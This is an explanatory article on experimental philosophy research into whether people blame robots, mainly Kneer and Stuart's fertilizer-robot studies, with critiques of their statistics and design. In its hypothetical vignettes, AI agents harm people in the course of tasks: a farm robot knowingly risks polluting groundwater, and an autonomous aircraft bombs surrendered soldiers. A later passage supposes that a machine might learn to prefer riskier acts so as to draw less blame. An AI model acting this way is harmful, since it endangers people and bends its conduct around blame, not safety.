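# Kneer and Stuart's "Playing the Blame Game with Robots" and how people blame artificial agents

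## Why it matters whether people blame robots

When a machine causes harm, people may fault the machine, the company that runs it, the engineers who built it, or nobody at all. Psychologists and philosophers study these reactions by experiment. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), the philosophers Markus Kneer and Michael T. Stuart asked whether people blame a robot that knowingly takes a risk with human health, and whether the blame depends on what people believe the robot can understand. Kneer was then at the University of Zurich and Stuart at the University of Tübingen. Kneer is now a professor at the University of Graz, where he heads the group on the ethics of AI. According to the university's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* page, the group also studies whether people think AI can lie or make art.

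Kneer and Stuart's participants did blame the robot, at least when it had some grasp of human minds. Many philosophers had expected otherwise, because they thought it absurd to blame a machine. A late commuter who blames a traffic jam only means that it held her up. In a sister study, *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) use the traffic jam to distinguish causing something from being at fault for it, then review philosophers' accounts of blame. Some say that to blame is to judge, perhaps without emotion, that someone deserves a poor moral grade or has shown ill will. Others say that blaming requires feeling resentment, indignation, or, when one blames oneself, guilt. Miranda Fricker argues that blame aims to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. A robot looks like a poor target on all of these views, because it has no ill will, resenting it seems silly, and nobody expects it to be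 sorry.

### The responsibility gap

If the machine cannot be at fault, somebody else ought to be. Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, described the problem this creates in a 2004 paper. John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (The Irish Times, 2023).

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, it is fairly clear who has that control. The manufacturer states in the manual what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A learning machine disrupts this division of responsibility because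 it changes its own rules while it runs. Matthias imagines an office elevator that has adapted to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent that particular wait. The wait is not simply a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn.

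Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered, not through a malfunction but for bad reasons of its own, and asks whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned the buyers about the weapon's limits, and a system that learns can make choices they never foresaw. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, because an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target. But an autonomous weapon picks its own targets, and the more it really chooses, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for the choice.

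The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow grants that robots can cause deaths, but "we typically baulk at the idea that they could be morally responsible." He argues that whoever is responsible must be a fit subject for punishment, and that punishment requires suffering. One could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it. Sparrow thinks this might satisfy a wish for revenge, but would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way we found morally compelling. He concedes that some readers may not share this intuition.

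Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, put the general argument into three lines, which come to this:

1. Self-learning, autonomous systems cannot bear moral responsibility for what they do.
2. In some situations no programmer, user or owner can justly bear it either.
3. So these systems can do harm for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

Critics mostly dispute the second line. Alex Leveringhaus, whom Stuart and Kneer cite, argues that a user who knowingly runs a risk is responsible for what the machine then causes. The law also has ways to hold users responsible. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, gives the example of a woman who mixes poison into the sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent and she is guilty, and perhaps a commander who uses a robot is in the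 same position as the woman. The comparison works less well when the commander did not intend the harm and could not have foreseen it, which is the case Matthias and Sparrow had in mind.

The first line of argument has met less resistance, but it mixes two claims. One is that machines do not deserve blame, which no survey could refute. The other, implied by Sparrow's word "we", is that people in general will not blame them. This second claim is a guess about psychology, and it matters quite a lot once the question shifts from who deserves blame to who will get it.

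### The retribution gap

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) starts from evidence that people are retributivists by nature: when someone does harm, they want to punish the culprit because he deserves it, and not mainly to deter others. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. If Matthias and Sparrow are right, neither the robot nor its makers will deserve punishment. Danaher calls this mismatch between the desire to punish and the lack of a suitable culprit a retribution gap. He thinks it is harder to close than a gap in compensation, because an insurance fund can pay a victim when no one is guilty but can't provide someone who deserves punishment.

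Danaher fears that people will fill the gap with scapegoats, and Kneer and Christen distinguish two ways this could happen. People may misplace blame by accident, either by condemning a programmer who took every reasonable precaution or by faulting the robot and excusing a careless owner. Or someone may misdirect blame on purpose. Manufacturers, for example, could study the quirks in how people assign blame and design their robots to attract it. Danaher had some evidence of such quirks from a 2006 experiment by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds, in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. A firm that wanted its robot to take the blame would therefore have a reason to build one that doesn't explain itself.

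Danaher expected people to blame the manufacturers and programmers far more often than the robot. But he took seriously the possibility that people might blame the robot, and illustrated it with Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in the BBC comedy *Fawlty Towers*, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. If people treat robots as Fawlty treats his car, they may find an outlet for their wish for retribution, but only because they have fooled themselves about who deserves it.

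Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, objects that an urge to punish is no evidence that punishment is justified, and that people ought to work on such urges as they would on an unwanted prejudice. He does not doubt that the urge is real. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. His objection may well defeat the idea that an unsatisfied wish for retribution is a moral problem in itself, but it is much weaker against the worry about firms, since a company can profit from misdirected blame whether or not the blame was justified. People who don't believe in responsibility gaps can share that worry. If Leveringhaus is right and the user is at fault, any blame that shifts from the user to the machine spares someone who deserves it.

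### The early experiments

So it matters whether Sparrow guessed right, and by 2015 there was evidence that he had not. That year Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues compared how people judge human and robot agents in a version of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about killing one person to save several. A train without brakes is about to kill four coal miners. A repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill one.

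Participants separately judged the wrongness of the act (switching the train or leaving it alone) and how much blame the agent deserved for it. Someone caught in a dilemma may do something wrong and still not deserve blame. Scheutz and Malle report in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* that, on a blame scale from 0 to 100, the man averaged 60 if he switched the train and 12 if he did not. The robot averaged 40 and 29. People blamed the robot in both cases, but less than the man for killing the one and more than him for letting the four die.

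Stuart and Kneer sum up the work of Malle's group by saying that roughly 60–70% of participants felt comfortable blaming artificial agents, but the figures in individual studies vary more widely. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz mention that about 30% of participants in the mine studies dismissed the idea of an artificial moral agent. In *AI in the Sky* (2017), Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz described a decision whether to launch a missile at terrorists, with a child in danger, or call off the strike. Of their respondents, 72% were comfortable morally judging an AI that made the decision, but only 51% were comfortable judging an autonomous drone. The finding that people hold the machines and a human pilot to the same norms covers only the respondents who were willing to judge the machines.

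Findings are more mixed on whether people blame robots more or less than humans. Of the studies Stuart and Kneer review, two found that people blame a self-driving system more than a human driver for the same accident. Another found that people blame an AI as much as a human for deciding a prisoner's parole on racist assumptions. In cases taken from real events, such as a Twitter bot that posted hate speech, people usually faulted the AI less than the humans involved.

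Small changes to a story can also affect the result. Scheutz and Malle rewrote the mine story so that hitting the single miner is what slows the train down, and the difference between man and robot disappeared. The 199 participants gave about 42 points of blame for switching the train and about 22 for leaving it, whoever made the choice. (The new text also talked more about saving lives, so it is hard to know which change had this effect.) When Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the story, people judged a mechanical-looking robot differently from a human, but not a humanoid one. The extra blame for a robot that fails to step in seems to hold across countries, since Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found it in both Japan and the United States. These results show that many people are ready to blame a machine, which was the point in dispute, but they do not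 yield a general rule about who gets more blame.

### Guilty minds

Kneer and Stuart hypothesized that people blame machines because they attribute guilty states of mind to them. Lawyers call such a state *mens rea*, which includes intention, knowledge and recklessness. Much of criminal law depends on it. Danaher notes, for example, that murder requires an intention to kill or seriously injure, while recklessness can be enough for manslaughter.

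Recklessness means knowing that an act carries a substantial risk of harm and doing it anyway. Kneer and Stuart use three examples to show who can be reckless. It makes little sense to say that a toaster should have known better than to keep running when that would start a fire. A toddler is a doubtful case, but an adolescent who plays with matches can certainly be reckless. Kneer and Stuart wanted to find out where people would place an AI system among these cases. Earlier researchers had mostly described machines that killed on purpose or knowingly. Recklessness requires less of an agent, so it seemed better suited to finding the minimum requirement. Lawyers disagree, as Danaher points out, over whether a reckless person must see that the risk is substantial or need only see a risk that others would call substantial.

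The hypothesis already had some support. In a 2016 study by John Voiklis, Malle and others, participants who explained why they blamed a robot cited its thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose, just as they did for a human. When they explained why an act was wrong, they instead cited its consequences or a rule against it. If people reason this way, changing what a robot seems to know should change how much they blame it but have little effect on how wrong they think its act was.

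But when the researcher Jaime Banks asked people outright whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no. People may talk about a machine's beliefs only because this helps them predict what it will do, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Other researchers explained the findings on self-driving cars without assuming that people see the machine as guilty. People may sympathize with the human driver and forgive him a little, or they may react worse to harm that a machine causes. To separate these possibilities, researchers had to change the robot's mental abilities and keep the rest of the story the same. The answer matters in practice because, if the hypothesis holds, a firm could shed blame merely by advertising a machine that "knows" and "understands".

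### How to read the experiments

Kneer and Stuart used a vignette experiment, in which people read a short story and rate it. The researchers write several versions that differ in a detail or two, such as what the robot can do or whether anyone gets hurt, and assign each reader to one version at random. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail is the likely cause. Readers usually answer on a scale from 1 to 7. If the scale runs from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", an average below 4 means that readers leaned towards rejecting the statement, but if it runs from "no blame" to "a lot of blame", an average of 3 still means some blame. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the changed detail had no effect, and by convention researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.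 With enough readers even a trivial difference becomes significant, so these studies measure the size of an effect with partial eta squared. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation in the ratings tied to one factor, after excluding variation tied to the other factors. A common rule of thumb treats 0.01 as small, 0.06 as medium and 0.14 as large.

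## The fertilizer experiment: robots of three levels of ability

Malle and Scheutz had used drawings to show that a robot's looks affect how people judge it. But looks only hint at a robot's mental abilities, and Kneer and Stuart wanted to vary those abilities directly. They also suspected that earlier studies, including one of their own, had described machines in such human terms that readers could hardly avoid treating them as people. So they wrote a story in which only the robot's abilities and the outcome varied. They published the results in March 2021 as a five-page paper for a conference on human–robot interaction.

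In the story, a farming company named Shill & Co. relies on Jarvis, an AI-driven robot, to manage its potato fields. This year Jarvis uses a new fertilizer, although it is aware of a 20% chance that the fertilizer will pollute the groundwater, which could harm people nearby. Half of the participants read that nobody was harmed. The other half read that the fertilizer polluted the groundwater and caused serious health problems for many people in the area.

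Kneer and Stuart label their three robots unsophisticated, semi-sophisticated and sophisticated. Plainer names are easier to keep apart:

- The basic Jarvis works with concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but lacks the concepts of pollution and human health. It can interact with people only in limited ways and has no theory of mind, which is the ability to form and test ideas about what others think and feel.
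- The social Jarvis also has the concepts of pollution and human health. It can use language with people, and it makes guesses about their mental states and checks them against what it observes.
- The emotional Jarvis can do all of this and has something like emotions too. It learns what distress is by associating it with a low battery or an overheated motor, and what flourishing is by associating it with a stable internal state.

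Three robots and two outcomes make six versions of the story. Kneer and Stuart recruited 374 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded those who failed an attention test or a comprehension check, which left 347, or about 58 for each version. The remaining participants had an average age of 42, and just under half were women.

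Each participant answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Three were about whether Jarvis knew that using the fertilizer would put local people's health at risk, whether using it was wrong, and how much blame Jarvis deserved for doing so. The other three were about whether Shill & Co. knew that using Jarvis would put people's health at risk, whether it was wrong to have Jarvis manage the fields, and how much blame the company deserved for that decision.

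Kneer and Stuart don't ask participants about recklessness directly. They use the answer about knowledge to measure it, because participants already know from the story that Jarvis went ahead. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether participants thought a 20% chance was a substantial risk, which the definition of recklessness requires.

### What changed with ability

Kneer and Stuart analysed the ratings by analysis of variance. This method compares the variation that goes with a factor, such as the robot's ability, with the variation left over among people who read the same version. Call the two amounts A and E. The F value is A/df1 divided by E/df2, where df1 and df2 (the degrees of freedom) adjust for the number of groups and of participants. Partial eta squared is A/(A + E), so a reader can work it out from a published F value:

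partial eta squared = (F × df1) / (F × df1 + df2)

With three robots, df1 is 2, and with 347 participants and six versions, df2 is 341. For the claim that Jarvis knew of the risk, F was 90.06, so partial eta squared is 180.12 / 521.12, or about .346 (Kneer and Stuart print .347). For the blame people gave the company, F was only 2.92, so it is 5.84 / 346.84, or about .017. By the usual rule of thumb, Jarvis's ability had a very large effect on how much knowledge people ascribed to it and at best a small effect on how much they blamed the company.

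The effects of Jarvis's ability on all six ratings were as follows:

| Rating | Jarvis: partial eta squared | Jarvis: p | Company: partial eta squared | Company: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the risk | .347 | < .001 | .036 | .002 |
| Acted wrongly | .003 | .622 | .071 | < .001 |
| Deserves blame | .131 | < .001 | .017 | .055 |

Participants blamed the basic Jarvis much less than either of the others, and were much less inclined to say that it knew of the risk. None of the three ratings differed significantly between the social and the emotional Jarvis. Kneer and Stuart suggest that the social robot may already have had everything people require in order to blame something, so adding emotions changed nothing. Whether anyone came to harm had no significant overall effect on any rating of Jarvis, although Kneer and Stuart's sister study got a different result.

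The paper contains two numerical errors, neither of which affects a conclusion. The text gives p = .475 for the effect of ability on wrongness, but .475 is the F value, and p is .622. The effect size for outcome on robot blame is printed as .009 but should be about .002 according to the formula above.

### Is theory of mind the threshold?

Kneer and Stuart conclude from the jump between the basic and the social robot that an AI system needs a theory of mind before people will call it reckless and blame it. They offer three possible reasons. The first is that a robot can't really know that its act might harm humans unless it knows what harm and humans are. The second is that a risk is something we want to avoid because it may lead to harm, so a robot that doesn't understand pain, for example, could calculate a probability without grasping that it is a *risk*. The third is that blame is a kind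 of social feedback, and it only makes sense to give it to something that could have a social relationship with us.

All three are plausible, but the experiment cannot show that theory of mind made the difference. The social Jarvis gains the concepts of pollution and health, the use of language and a theory of mind all at once. Kneer and Stuart acknowledge that it has more of the relevant concepts, but say that its understanding of human mental life is more important. Nothing in the design supports that ranking, and their own explanations point to different abilities. If the basic robot's problem is that it doesn't know what harm or humans are, giving it those concepts might be enough. If blame is social feedback, being able to talk might matter a lot. A follow-up could describe a robot that understands pollution and health but has no idea what anyone is thinking. If people blamed it as much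 as the social Jarvis, theory of mind would not be the threshold.

No direct replication seems to have appeared, but a later experiment by Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, came fairly close. They told 282 people about an armed humanoid robot on a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. The robot fires its machine gun in unclear circumstances, and a civilian girl later dies of her wounds. For half of the participants, the robot had better sensors, recognition, navigation and target tracking, and needed less human oversight. These participants blamed it more, averaging 3.53 against 2.95 for the other half. None of those improvements involves guessing what people think, so a robot can seemingly attract more blame without any gain in theory of mind.

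This result deserves caution because both averages on the agree–disagree scale lean towards rejecting the claim that the robot was to blame, and because the effect was much smaller than in the fertilizer experiment. Dawtry and Callan's test statistic converts to a partial eta squared of about .027, compared with Kneer and Stuart's .131. Perhaps theory of mind adds something that better sensors do not, or the two military robots were just more alike than the basic and the social Jarvis.

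Kneer and Stuart do not discuss another difficulty, which concerns their largest effect. In the story, the basic Jarvis is aware of a 20% probability of pollution but lacks the concept of pollution, and it is hard to see how both could be true. Participants also read that Jarvis had no concept of human health, and then had to say whether it knew that it was putting people's health at risk. Many would have answered no simply because they had read the story carefully. The figure of .347 therefore partly measures how well participants absorbed the description, and it is weaker evidence of how they attribute minds to machines than its size suggests. The effect on blame is more informative, because participants were not told how much blame Jarvis deserved.

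Kneer and Stuart also claim that blame depends strongly on people's willingness to call the robot reckless. They report that ratings of knowledge and blame were both higher for the social robot than for the basic one. This fits their hypothesis, but it would also happen if the richer description raised the two ratings separately, for instance by making Jarvis seem more like a person in general. To tell these explanations apart, one could check whether participants who ascribed more knowledge to a given robot also blamed it more, or run a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect on blame is due to the change in perceived knowledge. Kneer and Stuart report neither a correlation nor a mediation analysis.

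Dawtry and Callan used a related measure, how much agency people saw in a machine, with items such as whether it could exert self-control. In the military experiment, agency and blame for the robot had a correlation of .39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In two other experiments, people read about accidents in various settings, such as a car factory where a metal rod impaled a worker's shoulder. Merely calling the machine an "autonomous robot" raised both the agency people saw in it and the blame they gave it. In one of these experiments, the increase in agency statistically accounted for about half of the increase in blame. These results give decent support for a link between perceived mind and blame. However, they concern agency broadly, and Dawtry and Callan assumed that agency leads to blame without testing the reverse.

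Kneer and Stuart's finding about emotions is open to doubt because they did not ask participants whether Jarvis could feel anything. Some may have decided that a low battery and a hot motor did not amount to distress. If so, the experiment did not test whether a robot's feelings affect blame. Later evidence is divided. Dawtry and Callan found no significant relation between the feelings people saw in a robot and how much they blamed it, but hardly anyone saw any feelings, so there was little variation to analyze. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people about cases based on real scandals, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. People who thought the AI had emotions and a personality assigned it more responsibility, and this belief predicted their answers better than how capable they thought it was of planning and deciding.

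### Wrong acts without a culprit

Participants thought it about equally wrong for all three robots to use the fertilizer, which Kneer and Stuart find curious. They argue that only actions can be wrong, not mere events, so people must have seen the basic Jarvis as enough of an agent to do wrong but not enough of one to be reckless or take the blame. This raises the possibility of wrongs for which nobody is to blame, and they call for more research on it.

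The result may be less odd than it sounds. When people agree that it was wrong for Jarvis to use the fertilizer, they may mean mainly that nobody should use a fertilizer with a one-in-five chance of polluting the water, which applies equally to all three robots. This fits the earlier finding by Voiklis, Malle and others that people explain wrongness by consequences and rules. The sister study complicates this a little, since people there thought the act more wrong when the agent knew about the pollution. But the fertilizer story describes all three robots as aware of the probability of pollution, so judgments of wrongness need not have differed. Participants also still had Shill & Co. to blame, and they blamed it no less when Jarvis was basic.

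Stuart and Kneer later misdescribed this result in the sister study, where they wrote that people attributed more mental states, blame and wrongness to more sophisticated systems. They had found no such increase in wrongness in the fertilizer experiment.

### Did the company get off more lightly?

Kneer and Stuart's claim with the most practical importance is that people judge the company, Shill & Co., to be more reckless, more in the wrong and more blameworthy when it uses a less sophisticated robot. They infer that people may shift blame from humans to a sufficiently sophisticated machine, which a company could exploit. They advise anyone who worries about this to be careful about ascribing rich mental states to AI systems.

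The company's ratings for knowledge and wrongness fell when Jarvis was more than basic. For blame, the rating most important to the argument, the difference just missed significance at p = .055. Kneer and Stuart call it "trending" in their results but treat it as a finding in their abstract and discussion. A p-value of .055 is not much weaker evidence than one of .049, so it would be a mistake to conclude that there was no effect, but an effect size of .017 is small. They also write that the company's blame falls as the system becomes more sophisticated "beyond the relevant threshold". There is no evidence for this, because the company's ratings did not differ significantly between the social and the emotional Jarvis, so there was at most a single drop from the basic robot to the other two.

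Even if that step is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that any blame moved to Jarvis. Participants judged the company for "having Jarvis manage the fields", and a robot with no information about pollution is a poor choice for spreading chemicals. A farm that gave the job to a human employee who knew nothing about pollution would look careless too. On this reading, people fault the company for choosing an unsuitable manager, and the choice is better when the robot is more capable. Kneer and Stuart do not consider this explanation, but it fits their results rather well. The robot's ability had its largest effect on whether it was wrong to put Jarvis in charge (.071), a smaller one on whether the company knew this was risky (.036), and the smallest on blame (.017). If people had mainly been transferring blame from the company to the robot, we would expect the clearest change in the blame ratings.

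The questions make a transfer of blame hard to detect in any case. Participants rated how much to blame Jarvis for using the fertilizer and the company for using Jarvis, which are different acts. They rated each on a separate scale, so they could give both a 7. A better test would keep the company's decision equally sensible in every version, perhaps by making Jarvis the only robot on the market, and ask about blame for the pollution.

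Dawtry and Callan did ask about a single harm, the girl's death, and found no clear reduction in blame for the humans when the robot was more sophisticated. The commanding officer's average blame was 5.03 with the less sophisticated robot and 5.02 with the more sophisticated one, and the small drop for the soldier who operated the robot was not significant. People who blamed the robot more blamed the officer slightly less (a correlation of −.16), but there was no such relation for the operator.

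The choice of scale also seems to matter. When Joo had people divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties, those who read about a more humanlike AI gave the company a smaller share. On separate seven-point scales like Kneer and Stuart's, they rated the company's responsibility slightly higher, though not significantly. With a fixed total, people can give one party more only by giving another less, so this method may create some of the shift it is meant to measure. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) compares how mock jurors allocate fault when an AI system is a possible target and when it is not, which could help show whose share shrinks when the AI can be blamed.

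## A human, a company and a robot judged for the same act

Every participant in the fertilizer experiment judged a robot, so the results cannot show how people would judge a human who did the same thing. Stuart and Kneer had made that comparison in an earlier experiment, but they published it later, in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, which came out in October 2021, seven months after the fertilizer paper.

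The story is similar to the one about the three robots, except that the fertilizer is certain to pollute the groundwater and Jarvis is not always a robot. Some participants read that Jarvis was an employee of Shill & Co. Others read about Jarvis Ltd., a subcontractor, or about a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. Participants then read either "Jarvis knows this" or "Jarvis does not know this". The outcome depended on the weather. In a dry season, the pollution was severe and many people in the area became seriously ill. In a rainy season, the fertilizer became so diluted that nobody's health suffered.

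The experiment had twelve versions, which combined three agents, two states of knowledge and two outcomes. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. They excluded those who failed an attention check or spent less than 15 seconds on the main task, which left 513, or about 43 for each version.

The study includes a company because a company is a group agent, an organisation that people treat as a single agent that can know, decide and take the blame. Saying that a company has beliefs is about as controversial as saying that a computer does, yet people readily blame companies, both in conversation and in court. Stuart and Kneer mention the Bhopal disaster, which killed thousands. Many people hold Union Carbide responsible, while the company itself blamed a single employee. If people judged robots as they judge companies, philosophers could apply what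 they already know about group agents to machines.

In a preprint of the article, Stuart and Kneer predicted that people would blame the human most, the company less and the robot least, because they would increasingly doubt that the agent knew what it was doing. The effects on the four main ratings, in partial eta squared, were as follows:

| Rating | Who Jarvis was | What Jarvis knew | Whether harm occurred |
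|---|---|---|---|
| Acted wrongly | .001 (p = .758) | .189 (p < .001) | .018 (p = .002) |
| Deserves blame | .038 (p < .001) | .219 (p < .001) | .002 (p = .295) |
| Knew about the pollution | .009 (p = .103) | .574 (p < .001) | .002 (p = .328) |
| Wanted the pollution | .006 (p = .227) | .132 (p < .001) | < .001 (p = .877) |

Whether Jarvis knew mattered far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. For all three, participants thought it wrong to use the fertilizer knowingly and leaned against calling it wrong when Jarvis didn't know. They blamed the company about as much as the human. They blamed the robot a little less than either, and the difference was significant except where Jarvis didn't know and nobody got ill (p = .098). So the prediction was right about the robot and wrong about the company. In Malle's mine story, by contrast, participants blamed a robot more than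 a man for failing to step in.

Stuart and Kneer conclude that people ascribed a guilty mind to all three agents to about the same degree, and that this probably explains why the moral judgments were so similar. The knowledge ratings are weak evidence for the first claim because, as in the fertilizer experiment, participants had just read whether Jarvis knew. Desire, another part of a guilty mind, is a better test because the story left it open. But even when Jarvis knew about the pollution, the average desire rating was below the midpoint for every agent. Participants leaned equally towards denying that the human, the company and the robot wanted the pollution.

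The wording may also have helped make the robot seem like a person. In the article's main text, the robot is one "which can make its own decisions", but in the appendix, which reproduces the materials, it is one "who can take his own decisions". Kneer and Stuart later suspected that they had described the robot in overly human terms, and their suspicion seems justified.

The strongest result is the effect of knowledge on blame. The study randomly chose which participants read that Jarvis knew, so the difference in blame must come from that one sentence. Among the 181 participants who judged the robot, those who found robots likeable or fascinating blamed Jarvis about as much as those who found them worrying. Older participants blamed it somewhat less than younger ones (a correlation of −.20).

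### The slippery slope

To explain why people would accept that a robot knows something, Stuart and Kneer start from Dennett's account of how we predict what things will do. We can take the physical stance and apply the laws of nature, for example by working out how petrol burns in an engine. It is easier to take the design stance and rely on how a thing is supposed to work, for example that pressing the pedal makes the car go faster. With the intentional stance, we treat the thing as if it had beliefs and desires, and say that a self-driving car is signalling because it "wants" to change lanes. This is less accurate but much quicker, and some research suggests that people take this stance towards robots by default.

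Stuart and Kneer suspect that the shortcut misleads people. A robot does pursue goals, but people wrongly infer that it has mental states and then judge it morally because of those states. They call this the Slippery Slope hypothesis, which has two versions. On the moderate version, people slide into moral judgment quickly and without noticing, and would take back their claims about the robot's mind if they stopped to think. On the strong version, people mean what they say and would stand by it.

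To decide between the two, Stuart and Kneer showed participants the story again with four statements and asked how far they agreed with each, from 1 to 7:

- Jarvis knew he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis "knew" he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis had information that he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis was aware that he'd pollute the groundwater.

The choice of words had a small effect overall (p = .006, partial eta squared .015), but this effect did not differ significantly between the agents (p = .390). If people meant a robot's knowledge only as a metaphor, they should have preferred the scare quotes or the cautious "had information" for the robot, but not for the human. Stuart and Kneer take the lack of a significant difference as support for the strong version. The result fits Kneer's finding that people are as willing to say that a robot lied as to say that a human did.

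The result contradicted the preprint's prediction that people would say the robot didn't "really" know. However, the preprint's main text contains the same data and no Slippery Slope hypothesis. Stuart and Kneer seem to have worked out its two versions after seeing the answers, so the strong version was not a risky prediction that came true.

The bigger problem is that participants rated each wording separately and could agree with all of them, so they never had to choose. Anyone who knows that the groundwater will be polluted also has information that it will be, so a person who gives both statements a 7 is being consistent, whether they think the robot literally knows or are speaking loosely. Someone who says that a chess program knows its openings would presumably also agree that it "knows" them and has information about them. Yet in the fertilizer paper, Kneer and Stuart describe participants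 as having had a choice between "knowing" with and without scare quotes, and as having mostly refused to downgrade to the version with scare quotes.

It is also doubtful that participants understood the purpose of the scare quotes. Across the whole sample, ratings of knew and "knew" correlated at .967, so people treated them as nearly the same statement. Some may have read the quotation marks as emphasis, especially as the words were in bold. The company also got the same pattern of answers as the robot. If these answers show that people literally believe in robot minds, they also show that people literally believe Jarvis Ltd. has a mind. Some philosophers would accept that, but four rating scales are weak evidence for it.

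A more informative test would have participants choose between "Jarvis knew" and "Jarvis didn't really know, but had the information", or say in their own words what they meant. Until someone runs such a test, the moderate version remains possible, and so does the simpler idea that people went along with the story.

### The inverse outcome effect

People usually blame a human more when things turn out badly, even if luck made the difference. In this experiment, participants blamed the human and the company more for a bad outcome when Jarvis didn't know about the pollution, but not when Jarvis did. But they blamed the robot less when people got ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. The difference was significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) but not when it didn't (p = .078). When people got ill, participants also blamed the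 robot less than the human or the company.

Neither p-value is strong evidence by itself, and nobody had predicted the effect. However, the two results come from separate groups of participants and point in the same direction. Combining them with Stouffer's method, a standard way to pool independent tests, gives a p-value of about .008. There is also strong evidence that the outcome affected blame differently for different agents (p < .001, partial eta squared .040). Based on this experiment alone, it would be reasonable to think there was a real effect.

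The fertilizer experiment makes that much harder to believe. It used a very similar story and had nearly twice as many people judging a robot (347 compared with 181), but the outcome had no significant effect on how much they blamed it (p = .418). The experiment would very probably have detected an effect as large as the first one. *Guilty Artificial Minds* cites the fertilizer paper for other purposes but doesn't mention this result.

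The stories do differ. In the fertilizer experiment, the robot knew only of a 20% chance of pollution, and participants read much more about what it could do. They also rated the company, Shill & Co. Stuart and Kneer think the effect occurs because when people get hurt, we want to find a human who will answer for it, so we play down the robot's guilt to make clear that the search isn't over. When nobody gets hurt, we don't need to search, so we blame the robot as readily as anyone else. If this is right, people who can also blame the company may feel less need to excuse the robot.

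The preprint had two more explanations. The first is that people use blame to teach. After a near miss they blame the robot so that it will behave better, but after a disaster they blame the human whose behaviour they think really caused it. The second is that people use blame to deter. Publicly unplugging a guilty robot would not frighten other robots, so people look for a human to punish as a warning to others. All three explanations imply that blame for the humans rises as blame for the robot falls. The experiment can't test this, because participants rated only Jarvis, not Shill & Co. or whoever built the robot.

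If people excuse a robot when it does real damage, the humans responsible may find it harder to shift blame onto it, which Stuart and Kneer see as hopeful. But they worry about machines that learn from what people tell them. If people blame such a machine less when it causes more harm, it might learn to prefer situations in which it knowingly runs a higher risk of hurting someone.

Participants still gave the robot substantial blame when it knowingly polluted the water, regardless of the weather that followed, so a robot that learned to avoid blame would do best not to use the fertilizer. This perverse lesson could arise only if the robot had to choose between two reckless acts and its trainers expressed blame without also telling it that the harm itself was bad. Given the result of the fertilizer experiment, there isn't yet much reason to expect this.

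### Is it a mistake to blame a machine?

Stuart and Kneer think people are mistaken when they blame robots. They call their view an error theory, meaning that people's judgments commit them to the existence of machine minds when there are none, at least for now. A machine can pursue a goal without believing or wanting anything, and all the philosophical accounts of blame they review seem to require a target with a mind. They also mention the possibility that AI systems belong in a grey area with children and some people with mental disorders, who have some but not all of the features of a full moral agent.

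Their experiment assumes that people are wrong to think a robot knows things. At best it could show that people sincerely think this, and it would take a philosophical argument to show that they are wrong. *Robots to Blame?* (2020) offers one, motivated by concern about what happens to our moral practices as robots take over roles that only people used to fill. It argues that blaming a robot violates the rational constraints on blame and on related responses such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment, and that blaming a robot is also morally wrong in itself.

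Altehenger and Menges make the opposite case in *The point of blaming AI systems*. They separate whether an AI system can be blameworthy from whether it makes sense to blame it, and mostly leave the first question open. They argue that blame is useful among people in several ways, and that if blaming machines would be useful in enough of the same ways, we have some reason to do it, though other reasons could outweigh this one.

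They concede that blame can't serve as retribution against an AI system, which probably can't suffer from it, but they doubt that retribution is worth having anyway. Whether blame can improve a machine's behaviour depends on whether engineers build machines that learn from it. Other uses of blame require nothing from the machine. Suppose a self-driving car prioritises getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. By blaming it, pedestrians can protest that their safety matters, show that they share certain values, and start a conversation about how cars should behave. People condemn long-dead slaveholders and Nazis for much the same reasons, although the dead cannot hear it.

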